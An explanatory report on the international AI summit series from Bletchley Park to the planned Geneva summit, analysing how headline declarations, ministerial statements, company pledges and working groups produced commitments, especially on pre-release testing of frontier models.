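# How International AI Summits Advance Commitments Outside Their Headline Declarations

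## The AI summits and the texts they issue

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss the development and governance of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The series has no founding treaty. Each host picks the theme and name, so the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 became the "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and the "AI Impact Summit" in 2026.

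Every summit so far has produced a headline declaration, the main political text, issued in the name of the countries that endorse it. Most press coverage is about this text and who refuses to sign it. Each summit has also produced secondary texts, meaning any other documents that record a commitment, such as ministerial statements, charters or company pledges. These contain many of the more specific commitments.

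### Four summits and their declarations

The UK government convened the Bletchley Park meeting of 1–2 November 2023 "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Attendance was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries present warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own national policies in response. The declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. New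 Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024, which widened the subject from safety to the "interrelated goals" of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Only ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration; China did not. The leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, and took note of safety pledges that companies made at the summit. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted a longer Seoul Ministerial Statement, again without China. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces both texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), along with a statement of intent on safety science that the leaders annexed to their declaration.

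France hosted the third summit on 10–11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It invited far more people than before, and CSIS counted over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. The Paris statement gave the aim as now being "to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides", and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investment to France. The signatories set out six priorities, including wider access to AI, environmental sustainability and a good outcome for workers. On safety, they mostly commended the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The copy of the statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Other copies have longer lists. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 names because it adds UN bodies, campaign groups and a company, Hugging Face, and lists Estonia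 twice.

The United States and the UK refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. According to CSIS, the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The UK told the BBC that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the declaration's list of signatories is an incomplete record of what Britain agreed to there.

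The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the Paris text, which it considered too vague. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

India held a five-day summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The declaration, dated 19 February, commits its endorsers to fostering shared understanding of "how AI could be made to serve humanity". It is organised under seven "Chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources, and under each one the endorsers acknowledged voluntary documents or platforms. They wrote that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", whereas the Bletchley countries had written about catastrophe.

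This time both the United States and China endorsed the text, though the American position on governance had hardly softened. The day before India released the declaration, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told reporters that the American endorsement was a sign of how little the text asked for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was milder and called the result "not completely inconsequential".

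Published counts of the New Delhi endorsers start at 86 and vary because governments kept joining after the summit and some writers count only countries while others add international organisations. On 21 February India's IT minister gave a figure of 86 countries and two organisations, so the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives 88. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. A copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), adds Bangladesh, for a total of 89. Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, when the news agency IANS reported 91 endorsers in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, misreports this as 91 countries, which is two too many.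 Colombia joined later, and the latest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD.

| Summit | Endorsers of the headline declaration | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand later) | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | no | yes | no |
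| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | yes | yes | yes |

The United States and China have therefore both endorsed the headline declaration at two summits, the first and the fourth. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU have endorsed all four texts. Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for the Geneva summit, according to its Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028.

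### Why the declarations are general, and what "non-binding" means

A host wants a long list of endorsers, and any government that dislikes a sentence can refuse to endorse the text. Drafters therefore cut or soften each sentence until every government they hope to include will accept it. A numerical limit on a model's capabilities, for example, is unlikely to survive, because it would have to suit governments whose companies build such models, governments with no such companies, governments that already regulate AI and governments that oppose regulation on principle. CSIS likewise says that the presence of more than 100 countries at the Paris summit made consensus "much more difficult".

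The finished texts show this softening. The Bletchley countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and each country decides what is appropriate. The New Delhi declaration, which has the most endorsers, uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages.

The number of endorsers cannot fully explain how specific a text is, though. The Seoul Declaration had only eleven parties, mostly Western or allied with the West, yet its wording still relied largely on verbs such as "support", "strive" and "aim". The next day, ministers from more than twice as many parties adopted a more specific text. Part of the reason is probably that a leaders' text has to cover every theme of the summit in a page or two, which leaves little room for detail on any of them.

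Leaders also don't usually draft the text at the summit itself. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the New Delhi declaration, EU officials sent member states a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its wording is almost identical to the final version, with placeholders for the endorsers' names. Most governments were left to accept or decline the text.

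All four declarations are also non-binding. Governments that endorse them take on a political expectation but no obligation under international law. Parliaments have nothing to ratify, courts cannot enforce the texts, and a government that ignores one risks only embarrassment or some loss of trust. A state that breaks a treaty, by contrast, is legally responsible, and the other parties can demand a remedy, sometimes in court.

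A government can endorse a declaration without joining the initiatives it announces, as the EU's handling of the Paris statement shows. The member states voted in writing on whether the European Commission should endorse the statement on the Union's behalf, and they finished on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), which gives the result, describes the vote as "Approval of an NBI", a non-binding instrument. Every delegation voted in favour, but Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join the new platform for public-interest AI that the statement announces, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". Italy is nonetheless listed among the Paris signatories.

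Governments can make precise, dated commitments in a non-binding text. When an outsider checks whether a government kept its word, precise wording often matters more than legal form, because a treaty can be worded so loosely that almost any conduct satisfies it.

### The other texts, and what counts as a commitment

Secondary texts come about in several ways. Some come from side tracks, which are negotiations or meetings held alongside the main summit with their own participants and results. Casovan describes one such meeting, held during the New Delhi summit by the council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Other texts begin in working groups, which the host sets up before a summit to prepare proposals or documents on one theme. The Paris working group on governance met for seven months and included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies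 and 10 civil society organisations, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

A host can also publish a chair's statement, reporting what participants agreed or acknowledged without their signatures. The UK published one, *Safety Testing* (2023), on the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. It covers cooperation between governments and AI developers, and lists as participants the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, is not listed. The leaders of the same ten countries adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later, so this smaller group formed in a secondary text before it had its own headline declaration.

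Neither kind of text consists mainly of commitments. A commitment here means a statement that a named party will do something that can later be checked. The ministers at Seoul made one when they wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds of severe risk, and that they hoped to have "proposals for consideration" ready before the Paris summit in February 2025. The verbs are weak, but the ministers named themselves as the party, the task is fairly definite, and the deadline makes it possible to check whether the proposals were ready in time.

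An aspiration has no such test. The New Delhi endorsers ended their declaration by writing that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI". Despite the word "committed", no one could say what a government would have to do, or fail to do, to break this promise.

An announcement is hard to treat as a commitment because it presents an action as already complete. The Paris signatories wrote that "Founding members have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". According to a note in Digital Watch's copy, the founding members were nine countries, so the other signatories had launched nothing. Even for the nine, the sentence only reports a past launch. Any undertaking about the platform's later funding, staff or users would have to be found elsewhere.

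Governments also use declarations to acknowledge someone else's initiative. The New Delhi endorsers wrote that they "take note of the Global AI Impact Commons", a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, "as a voluntary initiative". In diplomatic drafting, "take note" is very neutral and creates no duty to use the platform or pay for it. This may help to explain how the United States could reject global governance one day and appear on the list of endorsers the next. The Seoul leaders likewise "note" the company safety pledges, whose requirements apply to the companies and not to governments.

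Some sentences fall between these types. At Bletchley Park the countries resolved "to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The party and the action are clear enough, but there is no date or amount, so a government could cite almost any research grant as proof that it had complied. The Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Both commitments can be checked and appear in a headline declaration, but the UN General Assembly had already adopted them in the Global Digital Compact, so the summit could claim only a small share of the credit if the panel and dialogue came about.

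## How side tracks and working groups reach agreement

Most commitments outside the headline declarations follow roughly the same process. The host picks a theme and invites a group of governments, companies or both. Officials or envoys draft a text, and the invited parties agree to it in a way that is far less formal than ratifying a treaty. The drafters usually set a delivery date, often the next summit.

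### From the guest list to the deadline

The summit series has no membership rules, so the host decides who comes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, describes how this worked at Bletchley Park. The British government invited 27 countries and the EU to the first day, at ministerial level, and a smaller group of leaders to the second. All of the first group endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but only the leaders' group agreed to the statement on safety testing. A host therefore influences what a group can agree on when it chooses the participants, before any text is drafted.

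Heads of government rarely negotiate a summit's texts themselves. They appoint personal representatives, called "sherpas", to prepare the summit and negotiate for them. Henry de Zoete, who advised the British prime minister on AI until July 2024, was the UK's co-lead sherpa for Seoul. Velasco and colleagues argue that sherpas have leverage when the host is prominent, because they can use the event's visibility to get meaningful commitments from the other participants.

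Guests have leverage too, at least over the main declaration. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report from the summit's first day that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. The French kept the environment and the UN in the text, and the United States refused to sign. In a side track, the host can often avoid having to choose between its preferred wording and a guest's signature. It can leave a likely objector off the guest list, or let the objector attend and then publish the text without its name.

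Side tracks and working groups also reach agreement faster because they require less formal approval than a treaty does. The Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider led negotiations among 55 countries on the Vilnius Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. It was still not in force in February 2026, because governments that sign a treaty must then ratify it at home. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, published that month, Schneider (2026) hoped it would "soon enter into force". For a ministerial statement, a government only has to let the host print its name. A company needs only its own management's approval, and participants in a chair's statement don't have to formally approve anything.

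The last step is the deadline. At Seoul, the companies promised to present their risk frameworks in Paris, and the ministers hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds by then. Velasco and colleagues consider regular summits essential to turning early discussions into firm commitments. But deadlines tied to the next summit have two weaknesses. The next host did not set the deadline and may have other priorities, as France largely did. The intervals between summits have also grown, from under seven months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva, so a promise to act "by the next summit" now allows far more time than it once did.

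### Seoul: four texts, three memberships

The Seoul summit is the clearest example of a host using different groups for different purposes. Leaders produced two texts there, ministers produced one and companies produced one.

| Text | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | not in the leaders' group |
| Statement of intent on AI safety science, annexed to the declaration | the same 10 countries and the EU | not in the leaders' group |
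| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | invited, did not endorse |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | one Chinese company, Zhipu AI |

The leaders met by video link, in the same small group that had met on the second day at Bletchley Park. Most of them already had an AI safety institute or planned one, so agreeing that the institutes should cooperate committed them to little that was new. The institutes later formed an international network, which by January 2025 included nine countries and the EU's AI Office. All of the nine except Kenya came from the Seoul leaders' group. If the hosts had opened the statement of intent to every country at Bletchley Park, many of the endorsers would have had no institute to contribute.

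The ministers' group was much wider than the leaders'. Its list of endorsers differs slightly from the Bletchley Park list, with Mexico and New Zealand added and Brazil, China and Ireland missing, although Velasco and colleagues describe the participants as the same. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the ministers' statement. The plan to work on risk thresholds therefore had support well beyond the close allies of the United States, unlike the leaders' text.

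The companies' pledges cover how a developer assesses and limits the risks of its own models, which a government could not have promised on a company's behalf without legislation. Having companies sign also let a Chinese developer take part while the Chinese government stayed off both intergovernmental lists. Velasco and colleagues call the pledges the first "genuinely global agreement" among advanced AI companies from so many regions. The description is fair geographically, although a single company represents little of the Chinese industry.

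China is absent from the two government lists for different reasons. It was never part of the leaders' group, so its absence from the Seoul Declaration doesn't show what Beijing thought of the text. According to Velasco and colleagues, China did take part on the second day, so its absence from that day's list looks more deliberate.

### How Paris and New Delhi prepared their texts

Seoul's hosts had about six months to prepare and relied mainly on sherpas. France had longer and set up a larger process. It invited about 90 countries and planned two "Science Days", a cultural weekend and dozens of side events around the two official days, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The organisers divided the preparations into five work streams, each led by a French envoy: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation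 and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the whole subject of the first summit, became part of the stream on trust.

These groups were more open than negotiations between sherpas. An Indian and a French official co-chaired the governance group, and almost half its members were companies, civil society groups or international organisations. A mixed group like this can't adopt an intergovernmental text, and its co-chairs reported on the work under their own names. Other proposals, such as the platform for public-interest AI, reached the summit as separate initiatives with their own founders.

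India set up seven working groups, one for each of the "Chakras" in the New Delhi declaration, with co-chairs from both richer and poorer countries. Experts outside government could also contribute through events that India's IT ministry recognised as official preparation for the summit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held one in New Delhi with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. The Indian government's principal scientific adviser attended, and the organisers intended the findings to inform the summit's outputs. The event was private, so only invited people could contribute this way.

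The New Delhi groups' drafts reached the summit differently from those in Paris. The groups finished their documents as voluntary texts or platforms, and the declaration's endorsers acknowledged them under the relevant pillar without having to join any of them. India therefore avoided negotiating each document separately, and dozens of countries could acknowledge all of them at once. However, the list of endorsers is a poor guide to who will use the documents, whereas the founders of a Paris initiative had at least identified themselves as supporters of that project.

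### The argument for small groups

Many people who follow the summits believe that small groups agree on more than large ones. The argument has four premises:

1. Each party can demand changes in return for its agreement, so every additional party tends to weaken the text.
2. A few countries and companies build the most advanced AI, so a small group can cover most of the conduct that matters.
3. Experts with a narrow subject can settle technical details that a general meeting would never reach.
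4. Other countries can adopt the result later, after the first group has tried it.

Velasco and colleagues rely mostly on the first three. They cite the political scientist David Victor, who in 2006 made a similar case about the effect of numbers on climate negotiations. They also point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an agreement that succeeded partly because its scope was clear.

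The evidence from the AI summits is mixed. At Seoul, the ministers agreed on a more specific text than the much smaller group of leaders did. This may be partly because ministers responsible for technology can discuss thresholds in some detail.

The second and third premises are also hard to satisfy together. A group covers most advanced AI development only if it includes both the United States and China, but the two governments disagree on many issues. The Seoul leaders' group was easier to manage partly because it left China out.

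*Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, relies mainly on the fourth premise. It was published the day before the date on the New Delhi declaration. It called the summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and expected no meaningful agreement on international governance. Chatham House would rather see researchers and officials develop solutions at expert or regional meetings and bring them to large gatherings once people trust them. Its examples include scientific reports that China and Western countries can both accept, work on technical standards, and efforts by civil society groups to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Countries with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then promote the results.

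The leaders at Seoul could commit their governments, at least politically, while a conference of scientists can only make proposals that governments must then take up. Chatham House acknowledges that many efforts will fail without American and Chinese support, and that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power. Part of its answer is to have plans ready for a crisis, when governments may be more willing to listen. That is sensible, but governments may still never adopt the plans.

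There are few examples so far of a summit text growing in this way. The clearest is probably the company pledges, since Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits. In that case, legislators and regulators scaled up the commitments without a larger summit.

### Who stays outside, and when it matters

A small group whose decisions affect the whole world can seem illegitimate, and Velasco and colleagues anticipate the charge that "a small club of rich countries" is deciding for everyone else. The core group they suggest has 16 members: the Seoul leaders' group plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. It includes no African or Latin American country, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all at Bletchley Park.

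The UN takes the opposite approach with its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that it opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that people from more than 170 countries took part. But Velasco and colleagues argue that groups open to every country find it hard to keep to one subject and reach agreement.

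Civil society groups also complain of being left out of the main discussions, and a larger summit does not necessarily fix this. The New Delhi summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation. Its attendance is uncertain, since Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives 300,000, while Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also for Brookings, give 600,000 recorded participants. Alanoca and Okolo report that civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies attended. They credit this point to Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, who also noted that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson spoke on what Alanoca and Okolo describe as the summit's only all-women panel, which the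 organisers scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

Events on the fringe of the summits have partly filled the gap. Alanoca and Okolo write that as the official agendas narrow, gatherings such as AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium have become more formal meeting places for people who work on ethics and safety. An Indian university centre and the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from Africa, Asia, Latin America and similar regions to New Delhi for two full-day events, according to the initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026).

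The size of a summit is a poor measure of how open its negotiations are. People at fringe events can meet and compare evidence, but they can't add text to a ministerial statement. A seat in a working group gives more influence over the wording. The Paris governance group had ten civil society members out of 52, while New Delhi had hundreds of thousands of visitors who took no part in the drafting.

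The strongest objection to side tracks is that they can leave out governments whose consent a commitment needs. How much this matters depends on what the group has promised. Ten countries can develop common methods for testing models and benefit from them even if China doesn't take part. They gain much less from agreeing to stop development at a particular risk threshold if companies elsewhere continue past it. Side tracks that leave out a major power are therefore better suited to research and testing than to limiting development.

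The United States and China are both difficult to bring into an agreement. Brookings reads the American endorsement in New Delhi as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. China supports multilateral governance in principle, and IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led its delegation to New Delhi and called for deeper cooperation. For now, a carefully worded voluntary text is probably the most both governments would accept.

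### The Oxford proposals for a lasting structure

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, because they thought the series was losing focus and relied too much on each host improvising. They tried to keep the advantages of a small group without closing the summits to everyone else.

Their main idea is to divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover governance of the most advanced AI. Its members would qualify by criteria such as AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers or experience of regulation. Leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest, with a wider range of countries and an agenda set by the host. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on Track 1.

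Several other proposals support this division. The Track 1 countries would choose hosts two years ahead through bids and a vote, with the role rotating between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika". A small permanent secretariat would work with staff appointed by each host. Between annual summits, ministers and technical experts from the core group would meet to review the science and check progress on earlier promises. These meetings would directly address the problem of deadlines, because the group would follow up on commitments before the next host took over the agenda.

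The memo draws on inside knowledge from a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, but some of its contributors have a stake in its conclusions. De Zoete helped negotiate the Seoul texts that the memo praises, and two contributors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a place in Track 1. The memo names 30 authors and cautions that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

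Velasco and colleagues also give a good reason to be cautious about their own plan. Heads of government have put effort into the summits partly because each host could shape the event to suit itself. A secretariat with fixed rules would limit that freedom, and governments might then lose interest. The memo also notes that China does not belong to the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that already runs the Global Partnership on AI, so Beijing might not trust a secretariat based there.

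Eighteen months later, governments had adopted little of this. In an update also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford group found that the series still had informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The group renewed the call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

The main progress it recorded was that governments had announced hosts through 2028. This nearly meets the memo's request for more notice, but governments did not follow its method. Switzerland volunteered, and no core group voted on competing bids. In January 2026, the Swiss government said that it had prepared in close collaboration with India and that a final decision would follow in New Delhi (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

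Successive hosts also show signs of cooperation, although these fall short of a troika. The UAE's state news agency announced that the country would co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own (Aletihad, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke more loosely of "working with" the UAE, according to Swissinfo.

### What Switzerland has decided about Geneva

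Swiss officials have said repeatedly that they want the summit's results to last. In New Delhi, Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits and to avoid duplicating existing bodies. In May 2026, officials from the Federal Office of Communications told an online workshop that they wanted continuity and were considering how to "institutionalise the summit series", according to *Collective Stewardship* (2026), published by the Global Network Initiative, which co-organised the workshop.

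Participants at that workshop asked for a public register of commitments with named owners and timelines, reviews between summits and some form of independent monitoring. The Asian group suggested that anyone proposing a session should have to say who would own any resulting commitment and how others would review it. Participants also wanted money for travel, help with visas and a formal role for civil society in setting the agenda. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) records a similar wish from an earlier consultation for "concrete tools that remain useful after the Summit". Switzerland has not promised to meet these requests.

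The Swiss government settled the summit's strategy and organisation on 12 August 2026. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. The environment and communications ministry is leading the preparations. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or political outcomes. The stated aim is to develop partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit".

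Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications says that "Road to Geneva", a programme of preparatory events and consultations, will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisers can announce their own events on the summit website. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, has said that Switzerland wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries. The government has not explained how the results of these events will enter the summit's texts.

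The plans for follow-up are much less developed. By December 2026 Switzerland had announced no permanent secretariat, no technical meeting between summits and no public register of commitments. It still has six months to do so, but a secretariat that continues after the Geneva summit would also need the cooperation of the UAE, which will set the agenda for 2028.

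## What governments promised on model testing and risk thresholds

Two government commitments from the early summits deal directly with severe risks from frontier AI: the Bletchley Park statement on testing new models, and the Seoul ministers' plan to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Governments have since done a good deal of testing, but they have no shared thresholds.

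### The Bletchley testing statement

The UK government lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU in its chair's statement on testing, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral is French, and the other nine are American-owned.

Most of the statement's verbs are weak. In the opening sentence, the participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments" and developers to collaborate on testing. This is an opinion, which nobody can breach. The later sentences vary in how much an outsider could check.

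| Wording | Who | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations happen | governments | almost nothing |
| "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing | governments | whether a government spent any money |
| "will plan to" share results with countries where a model will be deployed | governments | whether results were shared, unless a government thought sharing unsafe |
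| will build an evaluations process in time for the next generation of models | UK AI Safety Institute | whether the institute was testing new models in 2024 |

Only the commitment in the last row has a named body, a definite task and something close to a deadline. The companies have even fewer obligations. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their own models, but no sentence requires a company to give a model to a government.

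The governments also limited their role to models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this gives the American government the leading role in testing almost all the participating companies' models. Britain's claim to test an American model rests on vaguer wording about cooperation between governments and each country's right to protect its citizens.

### Two accounts of the same agreement

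In its general summary of the summit, the UK government described the result much more strongly, writing that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The phrase "state-led" does not appear in the testing statement. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the result a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). A week later, ministers told both houses about a "joint agreement" to test models before and after release, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

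Other participants were more reserved. The German government was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute, according to the press release that contained Sunak's remark. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

If a company had released a powerful new model in spring 2024 without showing it to any government, it would have broken a central promise as worded in the summary, but none as worded in the testing statement. Anyone judging compliance therefore has to decide first which document's wording to apply.

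The testing statement is better evidence of what the participants accepted because it was the text of their own session, while the summary is the host's account of the whole summit. But the summary may reflect assurances that companies gave in private. In it, the British government wrote that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models, and it welcomed their commitments to let the institute test models before release. It did not publish the terms of those commitments. A fair approach is to judge whether a participant broke its word by the statement, and to use the summary when asking whether Britain got what it told the public it had.

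Even the stronger version does not specify how long before release testers should get a model, whether they should see the final version, or what happens if they find something alarming. According to the summary, participants discussed "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment, and several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. They left both ideas for future summits.

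### The UK institute's access before 2026

Sunak's government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in early 2023 and turned the taskforce into the institute at the time of the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that this was far more than the funding for the EU and American equivalents.

Funding did not guarantee the institute access to companies' models. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know what the tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if testers found a risk. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute their newest models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. These complaints are consistent with the gap between the two Bletchley texts. Because the companies had never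 publicly agreed to a procedure, they could negotiate over one while still professing support for testing.

Access improved later that year. Anthropic let the institute test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and in November and December the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the British testers, saying that when they get access "they are just instantly running large-scale tests" (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues). The institute had clearly reached its first milestone by the end of 2024, although it had not seen some of that year's important models before their release.

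The next public dispute was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, labelled it experimental and published a safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its safety pledges. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British institute. According to Time magazine, however, the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

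The parliamentarians relied mainly on the pledges companies made at Seoul, but the case also exposes a weakness in the Bletchley wording. The participants wrote that testing "should be conducted before and after" deployment without defining deployment. A company can call a model experimental while many people use it, then treat a later date as the launch. The testing came too late if "deployed" means available to the public, but Google has a defence if it means released as a finished commercial product. The first reading makes more sense because early testing is meant to find dangerous capabilities before outsiders can use them.

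Labour won Britain's 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies with the most powerful models. Peter Kyle had criticised Sunak's inaction while in opposition, but as technology secretary he spoke of dealing with the companies with a "sense of humility", since they outspent the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have feared losing American investment. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026), the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model, and only legislation could change this.

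### American testing: from a legal duty to voluntary agreements

The United States briefly had a stronger basis because companies could not simply decline to report. Days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of models more advanced than any then available to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, wrote in January 2024 that reporting was about to begin under that act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies did not have to hand over their models. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

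In August 2024 the American AI safety institute announced that it had negotiated memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it as the government's point of contact for testing. The centre later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The two older agreements remained in place, but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the centre renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

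These agreements are more definite than anything a company accepted at Bletchley Park. Each company has signed one with a named government counterpart. A court might not enforce them, because a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions and lets either side withdraw. It is safer to call them written cooperation than contracts.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The news alarmed officials in Washington, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

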